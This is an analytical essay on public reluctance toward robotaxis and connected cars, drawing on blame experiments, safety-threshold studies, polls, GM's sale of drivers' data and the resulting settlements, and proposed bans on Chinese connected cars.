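Researchers have studied how people assign blame for crashes by giving them short stories about accidents and asking how much blame each party deserves. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes an experiment by Hong in which 248 people recruited online read about crashes that involved either a self-driving car or a human driver. They consistently blamed the self-driving car more, especially when the victim died. The paper cites three others that also report more blame for the car.

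In other experiments, however, people blamed the machine less. Stuart and Kneer had 513 people read about a human, an AI system or a corporation whose decision put others at risk. When harm followed, readers blamed the AI less than the human or the corporation. Stuart and Kneer argue that people look beyond the machine for a human they can hold responsible. Manoli and colleagues review other studies in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that deployed them. Bonnefon, of the safe-enough study, also worked on a paper whose title states its finding, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*.

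Some of this disagreement may be due to who else appears in the story. Readers can blame a careless driver or a company if the story mentions one, but otherwise they have only the car to blame. This doesn't explain Stuart and Kneer's result as easily, and the stories also differed in what went wrong.

Expectations probably matter too. Shariff and colleagues describe research on betrayal aversion, the especially strong reaction people have when something meant to protect them causes harm. People awarded larger damages to victims of a fire started by a smoke alarm than to victims of one started by a refrigerator. A company that advertises its cars as lifesavers may face the same reaction if one of them causes harm.

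All of these studies cover blame after a crash. They don't show that anyone turns down a ride because nobody would be answerable for a crash. Even the voters who disliked having no person there if something went wrong may have been thinking of someone who could brake rather than someone they could sue. Researchers could test this better by telling half the respondents that the maker must pay for any crash, and checking whether more of them accept the ride than in the other half.

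### How safe is safe enough?

Shariff and colleagues asked how safe a driverless car would have to be before people would ride in it. Their first study surveyed a nationally representative YouGov sample of 1,745 Americans. Half stated the minimum safety they would demand from a self-driving car sent by a ride-hailing company, and the other half did the same for a human driver. They answered on a slider from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents).

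Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. If this reluctance holds in practice, it could lead to avoidable deaths. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, has estimated that releasing the cars when they are 10% safer, instead of waiting until they are almost perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

The median respondent also estimated that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. This could be true for most respondents, because most drivers can be safer than average. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, nine of the ten beat the average of one accident each. Shariff and colleagues' second study, with 896 people, avoided this problem by asking people to rank themselves against other drivers, since only half of all drivers can be in the safer half. The median respondent still claimed to be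 safer than 76% of American drivers.

In both studies, people who thought more highly of their own driving demanded more of self-driving cars. Shariff and colleagues suspected that this high self-regard caused the higher demands, so they tried to reduce it. They recruited 1,925 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and told half of them that most people overrate themselves, including at driving. The people told this ranked themselves at about the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the others, and they also lowered the standard they set for human drivers. But the standard they set for self-driving cars hardly changed, and the small change could easily have been due to chance.

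The researchers had predicted that both standards would fall. The result suggests that people's high opinion of their own driving is not the main reason they demand so much of the cars, although the two are correlated. The correlation could arise because both answers used a 100-point slider, and some people may drag sliders further to the right than others do.

The double standard held up better. In the third study, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. Respondents would be passengers in either case, so giving up control of the car can't explain the gap. A few people were exceptions. In the second study, 19 would ride in a self-driving car from the least safe percentile, while only one would ride with a human driver that unsafe. Shariff and colleagues guess that these 19 are enthusiasts who would ride whatever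 the risk.

The exact thresholds are less certain. Participants in the second study read a question about how much safer than the average human a car would have to be before people would buy one, but they answered on a slider for the share of drivers it would have to beat before they would ride in it. Being 50% safer than average is a very different standard from being safer than 50% of drivers, and it is hard to know which one people had in mind. Shariff and colleagues also warn that the choices were hypothetical and that people might act differently with a real car.

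### Refusing a car that is "100 percent safe"

Many people say they would not consider riding in a robotaxi even if it were perfectly safe, which suggests that safety is not their only objection. In an Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report survey of 2,081 US consumers, conducted between 23 and 29 March 2026 and reported by Hawkins, 53% said they would not ride in a robotaxi and another 26% said they were not currently considering it. When told to assume that the technology was "100 percent safe", 42% still said they would never consider it, and 22% were not currently considering it.

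The group then asked respondents to choose between a 100% safe robotaxi and a taxi with a human driver. Only 12% chose the robotaxi, while 56% chose the human driver. With a $5 discount on the robotaxi, 19% chose it and 48% chose the human driver. About a third of respondents said no amount of money would get them into a robotaxi.

The group's surveys are easy to confuse. Molla's figure of 71% of voters who would not ride in a robotaxi comes from May 2025. The 53% figure from March 2026 does not show that refusal fell, because that survey let people say they were "not currently considering" it. The questions about a perfectly safe car come only from the March 2026 survey. The group also surveyed more than 8,000 people for a report on Tesla in August 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Is Deeply Unpopular, Survey Shows* (2025). Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reported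 a further survey of more than 3,000 people in January 2026, in which 52% of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere.

At face value, perfect safety would change the minds of only about a fifth of those who refuse, or 11 of every 53. That assumes respondents could accept the premise of a vehicle that is 100% safe. Anyone who doubted it may have answered about real robotaxis again.

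Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a share *p* of respondents accept the assumption, that they were no more or less opposed than the others to begin with, and that everyone else refuses at the old rate of 53%. To produce the overall figure of 42%, refusal among those who accept it must be 53 − 11/*p* percent:

| Share who accept that the car is safe | Refusal among those who accept it |
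|---|---|
| 100% | 42% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 25% | 9% |
| 21% | about 0% |

So if only one respondent in five took the assumption seriously, the results would fit the view that people object only because of safety. The published accounts give no sign that the pollster checked this, for instance by asking people afterwards how likely they thought a crash would be. The comparisons with an "equally safe" human driver in Shariff and colleagues' studies have the same weakness.

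It is unlikely that so few people accepted the question's premise, and there are other signs that safety is not the only concern. A third or more of the March respondents said they don't use taxis or ride-hailing, so many of them would turn down a robotaxi however well it drove. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Alignment Between Preferences for Adoption and Perceived Safety* (2023) reports that the level of automation people would prefer to own matched their view of its safety for about three in four, but not for the rest. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, many more people wanted a ride than thought the cars safer than human drivers. Safety evidently matters a great deal, but these polls don't show what share of the refusals it explains.

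### Job losses

Some objections to driverless cars would remain even if the cars never malfunctioned. HealthDay (2026) reports on a University of California San Diego analysis of answers that 4,631 American adults gave to Pew in late 2021. More than 60% would probably or definitely avoid riding in a driverless car. About 85% expected people such as ride-hailing and delivery drivers to lose their jobs because of the cars. Nearly 46% expected the gap between rich and poor to widen, while only about 6% expected it to narrow. Behram Wali, who led the study, says that people's willingness to ride is tied to these fears.

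Expecting job losses can't be very closely tied to avoiding driverless cars. If 85% expect job losses and a little under 40% would not avoid the cars, then at least a fifth of the sample must expect job losses and still be open to a ride. Similarly, many people shop online though they regret what it does to local shops. Others may have disliked driverless cars first and thought of the taxi drivers afterwards. The answers are also five years old, and far fewer Americans had a robotaxi service nearby then.

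The objection that automation takes jobs would apply to AI assistants as readily as to cars, since an assistant can replace a clerk even though it poses no risk of a crash. But this objection has nothing to do with personal data, so a better privacy policy would not satisfy someone who holds it.

### Control over an AI assistant

An assistant's maker can give users ways to limit it in place of a steering wheel. Users can set permissions that restrict what it can see or do, such as letting it read a calendar but not a bank account. They can require it to ask before it sends an email or pays a bill, and they can delete a conversation afterwards.

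Requiring approval before an assistant acts is the closest equivalent to a driver keeping a hand on the wheel. Permissions mostly make an assistant easier to predict, because it can't do anything surprising with a bank account it can't open. Deletion offers less than it seems to, since users can see a conversation disappear from the screen but must trust the company to have removed it from the servers. None of these settings determines who must compensate someone who loses their job because of a leaked conversation.

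The forecasting experiments give some reason to think that such controls would make people more willing to use an assistant. Being allowed to make small changes to the model's forecasts raised use of the model by more than 20 percentage points and improved people's opinion of it. But Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could see every number they changed, and none handed over personal data. A user may like being able to correct a draft email and still distrust the company that stores it. To find out whether privacy controls change trust, researchers would have to give some users real controls and others none, then ask both groups how much they trust the company as well as the product.

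People were almost as content to adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles as by 10. If the effect does carry over, they might be just as content with a privacy setting that does very little, and their trust would then rise without their data being any safer.

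## Data collection as a reason to reject connected cars

General Motors (GM) told drivers that it would not share their data with insurers without permission. It sold the data anyway, and some drivers ended up paying higher premiums, according to Nguyen's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026), a statement from one of the states that investigated the company. For years these customers wrongly believed they had a say over their data. Hardly any of them knew about the sales, so their answers to questions about data collection at the time would have reflected what they thought of GM's promise.

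### What a connected car records and who receives it

A connected car's outward-facing sensors monitor the road, a satellite receiver tracks its position, and a cabin camera may check whether the driver is paying attention. Some of this data leaves the car as it drives. *How Safe Is Your Data in Connected and Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes how cars can send their speed, location and direction to other cars, and exchange data with traffic lights, toll booths and the mobile network.

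Few owners see how detailed the record is. For *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 drivers, one of whom obtained her car's log from Tesla. It listed when the doors had opened and closed, the tyre pressures, and the car's speed second by second. Although she was a privacy researcher, she had not expected so much detail. None of the other drivers managed to get a log, mainly because only Californians could request one.

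Cars also record people who have not agreed to be recorded. Tesla's Sentry Mode stores images of anyone who comes close to a parked car, in case someone hits it.

Data can also get out through the phone apps that let owners unlock or locate their cars. Researchers at Northeastern University and Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, examined 21 recent vehicles and 30 of these apps. The set-up included a Faraday tent, which blocks radio signals, at a car-testing centre in Connecticut (Walford, 2026, *Study of Data Privacy in the Connected Cars*). The researchers found that 19 of the 21 vehicles contacted at least one outside company, and some of the addresses they contacted belonged to advertising and tracking services (Luke James, 2026, *Study finds many new cars share your data with third-party companies*).

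A carmaker may contact an outside company without giving it personal data, for example when it rents software or storage from Amazon. Smalley (2026) reports in *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says* that 28 of the 30 apps shared data with an advertising or analytics firm, but only seven sent an outside company personal data such as the owner's name, email address or precise location. The apps for four GM brands, Honda, Nissan and Lincoln sent the car's identification number along with a location or an email address. Each car has its own number, so a data broker could use it to work out whose trips were in its data.

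Carmakers replied that customers opt in to the sharing, and many said they bar some recipients from using or selling the data independently. Consumer Reports answered that drivers often don't know what they are agreeing to, and that some carmakers warn drivers that the car may stop working if they opt out. After hearing about the findings, Honda told one tracking firm to delete the location data it had received.

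### How driving data reached insurers

OnStar is GM's connected-car service, which can give directions or call an ambulance after a crash. GM's Smart Driver feature tracked people's driving, and the company presented it as a way to drive more safely. Smalley (2026), in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*, reports that most customers signed up at the dealership while buying their car, and that many described pressure to do so. The states alleged that dealership staff earned bonuses for signing people up and that GM ranked dealerships by enrolment. A single sign-up covered both services, so someone who only wanted emergency help could easily end up having their driving tracked too.

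The cars then reported when each trip began and ended, how often the driver braked or accelerated hard, and whether the driver broke the speed limit. GM sold driving data, along with names, contact details and locations, to two data brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions. The brokers meant to turn it into driver ratings that insurers could use to set prices, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). US regulators alleged in a complaint, summarised in Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GM and OnStar*, that insurers also used reports based on the data to refuse people cover. Throughout this period, GM's privacy policy stated that the company did not sell driving or location data.

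What drivers lost depended partly on where they lived. California forbids insurers to set rates from driving data, and the state's investigators found that the sale of this data had not raised premiums there. A driver in Oregon could lose the same amount of privacy but also risked a higher premium. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, warns in *On the Road to Risk* that connected cars also pose greater risks to victims of domestic violence, who may have good reason to hide where they go.

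California found that GM made about $20 million nationwide from the two brokers. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million. If both figures cover the same sales, GM earned about $2 per driver, which is less than a driver would lose in one week if their premium rose by $10 a month.

Customers who tried to check could get the wrong answer. The states alleged that GM told more than 370,000 people it was not monitoring them when it was. GM later removed these drivers from Smart Driver without telling them and did not withdraw the data that brokers and insurers already had.

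GM sold data to the two brokers from 2020 until 2024. According to the Los Angeles district attorney, quoted in the Times of San Diego (2026), the case began when one person asked for a report of the data held on them and found location data in it. The New York Times exposed the sales in 2024, and GM ended Smart Driver less than two months later (Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years*, 2026).

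### The orders against GM

The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, announced its complaint against GM in January 2025 and made its order final on 14 January 2026 (MLex, *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data*, 2026). For five years, GM may not give drivers' location or behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for lenders and insurers. For 20 years, it must get explicit consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected cars, with exceptions such as telling an ambulance where to go. Customers can ask for a copy of their data or for its deletion, and can switch off precise location tracking if their car has the technology.

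In May 2026, California announced a $12.75 million settlement with GM, subject to court approval. It was the largest penalty under the state's privacy law at the time, and the first case to enforce a rule against keeping data and reusing it for a new purpose. GM had collected driving data to run OnStar, kept it longer than necessary, and sold it. The company has 180 days to delete the driving data it kept, except data for limited internal uses, unless customers expressly agree otherwise.

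The biggest settlement came on 29 October 2026, when GM agreed to pay $220 million to 36 states. GM must also collect less driving data, ask for consent first, and supervise dealership staff more closely. The payment is about 8% of the $2.7 billion net income that the Times of San Diego reported for GM's previous year. GM said the agreement addresses a product it ended in 2024. When GM settled with the 36 states, Texas was still pursuing its own lawsuit, seeking a jury trial and up to $10,000 per offence. GM settled the other cases, so no trial has tested the regulators' account.

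A few days later, Ford promised not to sell its customers' driving data to data brokers or insurers (Gil, 2026, *Ford Promises Not to Sell Your Driving Data*). That would rule out what GM did, but it would not necessarily stop the data sharing found in the apps. Lincoln, whose app was one of the seven that sent out identifying data, is a Ford brand. GM had made a promise too, so it is reasonable for customers to want evidence before they believe Ford's.

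### What Londoners worry about

GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) covers both worries about robotaxis and trust in robotaxi companies to handle personal data. YouGov surveyed 1,053 adults in London between 12 and 19 June for the Greater London Authority (GLA), the city's regional government. Only 17% would trust robotaxi companies a great deal or a fair amount to collect and analyse their personal data, while 34% would not trust them very much, 39% would not trust them at all, and 10% didn't know.

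That makes 73% who have little or no trust in the companies with their data. But when the poll asked for people's main concerns about robotaxis, privacy came close to the bottom:

| Concern (up to three choices) | Share of Londoners |
|---|---|
| Response to unexpected situations | 48% |
| Road danger or collisions | 41% |
| System failure | 39% |
| No human driver | 28% |
| New and not fully tested | 28% |
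| Job losses | 25% |
| Hacking | 13% |
| Cost | 12% |
| Privacy or data collection | 7% |
| More congestion | 6% |

The limit of three choices explains some of this, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how many people reached it. The shares add up to 248%, including the 1% who chose "other". About 94% of the sample named at least one concern, since 4% had none and 2% didn't know. If all of them had made three choices, the total would have been 282%, which is 34 points higher. So at most 34% of the sample stopped early, and at least 60% used all three choices.

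That 60% could not report a fourth worry. A Londoner who worries most about emergencies, collisions and software faults, and then about data, would give the same answers as one who shares the first three worries but has never thought about data. The list also has at least five entries mostly about safety and only one about privacy, so someone anxious about safety can easily use all three choices on safety.

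But the limit can't fully explain this. By the same arithmetic, at least 17% of the sample named only one or two concerns. Even if everyone who chose privacy was in that group, at least 10% of the Londoners surveyed could have named another concern and didn't choose privacy.

The question format matters a great deal, though. When the AAA Foundation asked US drivers about each worry separately, 61% were highly concerned about data privacy at Level 5. Americans and Londoners may differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap between 61% and 7%. Privacy still came below malfunction and hacking in both surveys, so people seem to rank it below safety.

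The London poll also found that 29% were likely to use a robotaxi if one were available. Only 17% trusted the companies with their data, so at least 12% of the sample were likely to ride but did not say they trusted the companies. Most of that 12% could have answered "don't know" about trust. The 29% who were likely to ride and the 73% who distrusted the companies add up to 102%, so the overlap between the two groups could be as small as 2%.

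If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 21%. It is probably smaller, because willingness to ride and trust in the companies with data seem to go together to some extent. Men, people aged 35 to 49 and residents of inner London were more likely than others both to say they would ride and to trust the companies with data.

A person can distrust a company and ride with it without being inconsistent. Someone who books an ordinary taxi home through an app already gives a company their name, card details, pick-up point and address. A robotaxi adds more cameras, but choosing the ordinary taxi instead would keep little of this information private, so a person who distrusts both companies may choose between them on price.

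### Surveys elsewhere

*Public concerns and connected and automated vehicles* (Lee and Hess, 2022) reports an American survey of 914 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. When asked to imagine owning a car with an internet connection, 56% were somewhat or very concerned that IT companies were collecting information about where they drove. Only 33% felt unsafe about riding in a completely automated car with no driver.

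This is weak evidence that Americans care more about privacy than safety. Lee and Hess warn that their percentages do not represent the public. Most of the sample were men, about two thirds were 40 or younger, and all of them did paid tasks online, so they were probably more relaxed about technology than most people. The privacy question also described a connected car that the respondent owned, which many people do own, while the safety question was about a driverless ride, which few had taken. Most of the 56% who were concerned were only "somewhat" concerned (38% of all respondents).

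The survey is better evidence about who has each worry, because its statistical models adjust for age, education and other characteristics. Women had 1.4 times the odds that men had of being more concerned about safety, but there was no clear difference between the sexes on privacy. Liberals had 45% lower odds than conservatives of being more concerned about privacy, but the two groups did not differ clearly on safety. Hispanic respondents were less concerned than others about safety and more concerned about privacy, though there were only 63 of them.

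The same groups did not score high on both worry about crashes and worry about data collection, which suggests that the two worries don't both come from a general dislike of new cars. This makes it risky to use one to predict the other. People who turn down a driverless car because it might crash won't necessarily object to an AI assistant that stores their conversations.

The consulting firm Deloitte asked whom people trust with their vehicle data as part of the 2025 edition of its survey of more than 31,000 people in 30 countries. People in most countries trusted car manufacturers, but 31% in the United States, 30% in the UK and 26% in Germany trusted neither manufacturers nor other organisations, such as government agencies, cloud providers and insurers.

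The 30% for the UK and the 73% for London measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean milder distrust. Someone who trusts only Toyota doesn't count towards Deloitte's 30%, but might well distrust a robotaxi company that had only just arrived in London, and would then count towards the 73%. Deloitte's British interviews also took place in late 2024, before most of the GM settlements.

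Trust was highest in Wuhan, China, where the internet company Baidu runs driverless taxis on a large scale. Cai and Wang (2026), in *From Trial to Deployment*, gathered 336 usable responses there in October 2024 and March 2025, and 60% of respondents had ridden in one of the taxis. About 65% agreed that they trusted the technology to handle their data securely, while only 8% disagreed, and 66% agreed that the taxis were safe.

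Experience may explain some of the gap between 65% in Wuhan and 17% in London, but the way Cai and Wang recruited respondents may too. They handed out many of the questionnaires at robotaxi pick-up and drop-off points, where there are few people who refuse to ride. More than 80% of the sample were in their twenties or thirties. Fares were about a third of what ordinary taxis charged, which probably helped the company's reputation. Baidu is also a domestic company, so the responses don't reflect the suspicion that foreign makers attract.

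The question format probably raised the figure too. Respondents had to agree or disagree with a series of statements, and many people tend to agree with any statement they are given. About 77% also agreed that current laws on the taxis were insufficient and needed strengthening. People can trust a company with data and still want stricter laws, but respondents agreed with nearly every statement, which is a reason to be cautious about the figure.

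An even larger share, 68%, agreed that the taxis "offer good privacy", but this may have nothing to do with data. Cai and Wang used factor analysis, a method that groups questions which people tend to answer alike. The question about handling data was grouped with those about safety and reliability, while the privacy question was grouped, rather weakly, with those about punctuality, speed and fares. Respondents may therefore have seen privacy as a feature of the ride, and some may have meant that they could talk on the phone without a driver listening. A driverless taxi can be more private in that sense even though its cameras and computers record more than a driver would remember.

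Older evidence suggests that the Wuhan result is not due to Chinese indifference to privacy. Lee and Hess cite a 2014 international survey in which people in China and India were more concerned about location tracking and similar matters than people in Australia, Japan, Britain and the United States.

### The price of being monitored

Some car insurers offer discounts to drivers who agree to monitoring, so refusing can mean losing a discount, whereas objecting to data collection in a survey has no such consequence. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied one such programme at a major US insurer in *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021). Drivers could accept tracking for a short period in return for a possible discount on later premiums. Safer drivers were more likely to join, and those who joined became about 30% safer while they were monitored. Yet many drivers declined, and the insurer had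 to offer large discounts to attract the others.

Drivers who turned down monitoring may have valued their privacy at less than the discount, because they may also have disliked other things about being monitored. Suppose a driver knows that monitoring would save her $120 a year, expects to get the discount, and still declines. Avoiding monitoring must be worth at least $120 to her. But she might pay $50 to avoid the bother of signing up and using a tracker, and another $40 to avoid having to brake gently for months. Her privacy could then be worth as little as $30 to her.

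Even the $30 figure would be too high for some drivers. Someone who drives home at two in the morning and brakes late may expect a bad score and no discount, so we can't infer anything about his view of privacy from his refusal. Safer drivers joined more often, which suggests that there were others like him. We also can't infer anything about privacy from people who never read the insurer's letter. The discounts that drivers turned down therefore measure how much they disliked the whole arrangement, and we don't know how much of that dislike was about privacy.

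People's willingness to share data also depends on what it is used for. In Deloitte's survey, 65% of British respondents would pay extra for anti-theft tracking and 58% for emergency assistance, although both require sharing data with the carmaker. The totals don't show whether these respondents include any of the 30% who trusted nobody with their vehicle data. People can be willing to pay for location tracking that would help find their stolen car, yet want compensation for sharing the same data if it could raise their insurance premium.

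GM's customers had no chance to decide what payment they would accept for their driving data. According to Smalley's account of the settlement, the factory-built system collected far more data than insurers could get by offering discounts to drivers who used their trackers. A driver who had turned down her insurer's discount to keep her driving private could still have lost that privacy by buying a Chevrolet.

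### Why drivers accept monitoring

Perry and Ammari's interviews give some idea of how drivers explain data collection to themselves. The 16 drivers had used automated features at least three times a week for six months, and 12 of them drove Teslas. Perry and Ammari call the cars autonomous, but most had only partial automation. The drivers own their connected cars, and robotaxi passengers may think differently.

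Only three of them had specific privacy concerns about their cars. Thirteen excused the monitoring by comparing it with phones and online services that already track them. "The phone goes even more places with me, right?" said the privacy researcher who had obtained her log. Another driver was also unworried, though he thought his car revealed more about him than Google knew, because he could stop sharing his location on the phone but not in the car.

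If people judge a new product's data collection by what they already tolerate, the comparison could help AI assistants gain acceptance as much as it helps cars. Each product people accept would then make the next one's data collection easier to excuse.

Perry and Ammari see the drivers' attitude as digital resignation, in which people accept data collection they dislike because resisting it seems futile. They take the term from the researchers Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who offered it as an alternative to the "privacy paradox", the observation that people say they value privacy and then give it away. That observation can make people look irrational or insincere, but giving up is not irrational if resistance really is futile.

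Some of the drivers were resigned to data collection. Tesla required a cabin camera for the trial version of its most advanced driving software, and the privacy researcher said she was "not super happy about this" but accepted it because she saw no other way to get the software.

Resignation is a worse description of the driver who said he had not really worried about his data and added, "Maybe I should be but I'm not." A resigned person wants control, and he didn't express that wish. He sounds indifferent. Perry and Ammari argue that companies have cultivated such attitudes by making surveillance seem normal and necessary. They may be right, but the interviews can't show that companies caused these attitudes, because nobody interviewed these people before they owned smartphones.

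Others sounded happy to exchange their data for the benefits. One said the benefits outweighed the negatives "by far", and ten drivers thought Tesla and other makers needed the data to improve the software. Perry and Ammari accept that some people may have made an informed choice. How informed it was depends on which stage of data handling they had in mind. A driver who agrees to a cabin camera knows the camera is there, but can't see what happens to the recordings afterwards.

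The drivers distinguished between collecting data and sharing it, and were bothered by the sharing. One had read Tesla's privacy agreement and found nothing in it about third parties. GM's customers could have read their privacy policy just as carefully and reached a false conclusion. Much of the acceptance in these interviews therefore depended on where drivers believed the data would go, and those who stopped believing it might stop accepting the collection too. Five of the 16, though, already assumed that outsiders had access and seemed resigned to it.

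Sixteen interviews can show that these ways of thinking exist, but not how common they are. The sample also leaves out people who bought a different car because they found a cabin camera intolerable. Perry and Ammari point out that interviews may understate concern, because people in an earlier study had more specific worries once researchers described particular uses of their data.

A free and easy way to refuse would separate these attitudes better than more interviews. Resigned drivers should use it, since it gives them the control they had given up on. Indifferent drivers would mostly leave things as they are, and those who had accepted data collection in exchange for something would refuse only if they got too little in return. A switch buried in a settings menu wouldn't work, because many people never open the menu. For the next 20 years, GM has to ask its American customers for explicit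 consent. The share who refuse would be more informative than another poll, if GM asks the question plainly and publishes the results.

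## Rejecting a product because of who makes it

Americans can buy hardly any Chinese cars, partly because of what the makers or the Chinese government might do with the data, but they can still buy cars from General Motors, which sold its customers' driving data for years. People can also reject a product because of its maker for reasons unrelated to data, such as local jobs or a chief executive's politics. If they tell a pollster they are worried about privacy, that may not be why they rejected the product.

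### What governments fear from Chinese cars

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. The rule covers the parts that let a car communicate with the outside and the software that drives it. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). From model year 2027, carmakers with close enough ties to either country also can't sell new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

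The rule applies to any supplier that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, as the Bureau of Industry and Security defines those terms. It is based on who could give a company orders, regardless of the company's past conduct, so it bans a Chinese supplier with a spotless privacy record but not GM.

*Commerce Department Publishes Final Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chain* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington, says the rule's two aims are to keep data from reaching foreign adversaries and to prevent them from manipulating cars remotely. Remote manipulation is mostly a safety risk, since someone who can send commands to a car might be able to stop it on a motorway. The worry about data is largely about spying. China has had the same worry about American cars. Its military barred Teslas from its compounds in 2021 because of their cameras.

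Spying of this kind does the car's owner little noticeable harm, unlike the higher insurance premiums that GM's customers faced. Someone who commutes past the naval base in Norfolk, Virginia, loses little if her car films the gates, but a foreign navy might learn something from a thousand such commutes. A government can therefore have good reason to ban a car for its data collection even if buyers have little reason to object.

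Data is also only one of the reasons politicians give. In December 2026, members of Congress announced a deal on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban connected cars linked to China. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar calls the cars "rolling data collection devices", but only after discussing manufacturing, workers and trade. Senator Bernie Moreno and Representative Debbie Dingell talk about jobs and unfair competition and don't mention data. Storing all the data in Ohio would address Moolenaar's point about data collection, but it wouldn't protect jobs at Ford plants.

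The bill would keep Chinese cars out of America until at least 2042 (Stumpf, *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*). The House was due to vote on it in the second week of December, where it needed a two-thirds majority. In July, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, had warned that it would need substantial revisions before it could become law (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*). President Trump has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in America, so even the government is divided about them.

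### What buyers say about Chinese cars

Many Americans would consider buying a Chinese car despite worrying about their privacy. In a 2024 survey by the market-research firm AutoPacific, 44% of respondents said they would be very concerned about their privacy if Chinese brands went on sale in the United States, and another 34% said they would be somewhat concerned. Among people under 40, 73% were concerned and 76% would consider a Chinese brand, according to AutoPacific's *Younger Americans are Most Open to Chinese-Brand Vehicles and Overlook Privacy Concerns*. At least 49% of people under 40 must therefore have been both concerned and willing to consider a Chinese brand, which is at least two thirds of those who were concerned.

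Differences by age make privacy look like an even weaker explanation for refusal. Only about 26% of people aged 60 and over would consider a Chinese brand, 50 percentage points fewer than among the under-40s. Concern about privacy can be at most 27 points higher among older people, because it was already 73% among the under-40s. Older people may give the same worry more weight, but they may also remember when American car towns were richer, or prefer brands they know.

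Willingness to consider Chinese cars has since grown. AutoPacific's 2025 survey covered 18,000 people who planned to buy or lease a new car within three years. More than half would consider a Chinese brand, almost a quarter more than the year before (Gitlin, 2025, *US demand grows for Chinese cars despite privacy and security fears*). Concerns about data privacy and national security remained high, according to InsideEVs' *Americans Are Increasingly Open To Chinese Cars, Despite Geopolitical Tensions*.

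Other surveys found very different results. The consulting firm BCG found that 7% of US consumers would consider a Chinese-made vehicle. A study by Cox Automotive, a car-industry services company, found that 38% were very or extremely likely to consider a Chinese brand and 39% were unlikely to, according to GearCrushers' *69% of Gen Z Buyers Would Consider Chinese Car Brands, Study Shows*. The samples and questions differed, and it is easy to say you would consider a Chinese car when almost none are on sale. The results range from 7% to more than half, so it is hard to say how many Americans would refuse one at a dealership.

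None of these figures shows how many people would refuse a car *because* of data. AutoPacific asked whether people were concerned, not whether they would refuse. A poll described in the University of Chicago's *Few Americans own an electric vehicle* came closer to measuring how strong the dislike is. It offered people a Chinese electric car for $500, $1,000 or $2,000 less than an American one, and found that most preferred the American car "up to a point". The discount at which people switch measures their dislike in dollars but, like insurers' discounts for monitored drivers, doesn't show how much of that dislike is about privacy.

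Europeans can buy Chinese cars, and many do. Stumpf reports that Chinese brands took 14.6% of the European market in September 2026, up from 10.7% in the second quarter. Yet Gülen (2026) reports that about 93% of the 6,698 people in a Politico poll of EU web users did not trust Chinese technology companies with their personal data.

This needn't be a contradiction. Suppose that one adult in 30 buys a new car in a given year. If 14.6% of those buyers choose a Chinese brand, that is only about one adult in 200, and all of them could come from the 7% who didn't express distrust. It is much more likely that many distrusted Chinese companies but bought the car because it was cheap and good, though we would have to ask them to know.

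The same poll found that about 84% distrusted American technology companies, only nine points different from the figure for Chinese companies. So most Europeans who distrust Chinese companies with their data probably distrust American ones too.

### Tesla

Tesla is an American company, so Americans who reject it must have reasons other than its nationality. In 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, gave many of them a reason by leading DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. In a survey reported by InsideEVs, 33% of respondents said Musk's role there made them less likely to buy a Tesla. The share was 54% among Democrats and 30% among independents. Musk's role didn't change the car, so this objection is to the maker alone. The survey may overstate the effect, because people who were never going to buy a Tesla could also say they had become less likely to.

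The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report has repeatedly asked people about Tesla. In one of its 2025 surveys, 26% viewed the company positively and 39% negatively, and Tesla had the lowest trust score of the major electric-car makers (Gizmodo's *Tesla Is the Least Trusted EV in the U.S., Survey Finds*).

Tesla's driving software also puts some people off. The company calls it Full Self-Driving, although it automates driving only partially. CleanTechnica reports that in August 2025, 35% of survey respondents said the software made them less likely to buy a Tesla, 14% said more likely, and 51% said it made no difference. 48% thought the software should be illegal.

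The group's May 2025 poll asked the same voters about robotaxis and Tesla's Full Self-Driving, so it allows a rough comparison between distrust of Tesla and distrust of self-driving cars in general. According to Molla, 71% would not ride in a robotaxi and 77% would not use Full Self-Driving. The difference is small, at six points, but only the 29% who had not ruled out robotaxis from any company could show a specific dislike of Tesla's software. At least six points' worth of voters, or about a fifth of that 29%, must have rejected Full Self-Driving.

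Some of that fifth may not dislike Tesla, but want either to drive or to be driven, and see no point in a system they have to supervise. However, more people here refused the car with a driver ready to take over than the car without one, although the AAA Foundation's surveys found that having a driver made people worry less. Either the brand put them off, or the name made them think the car was driverless.

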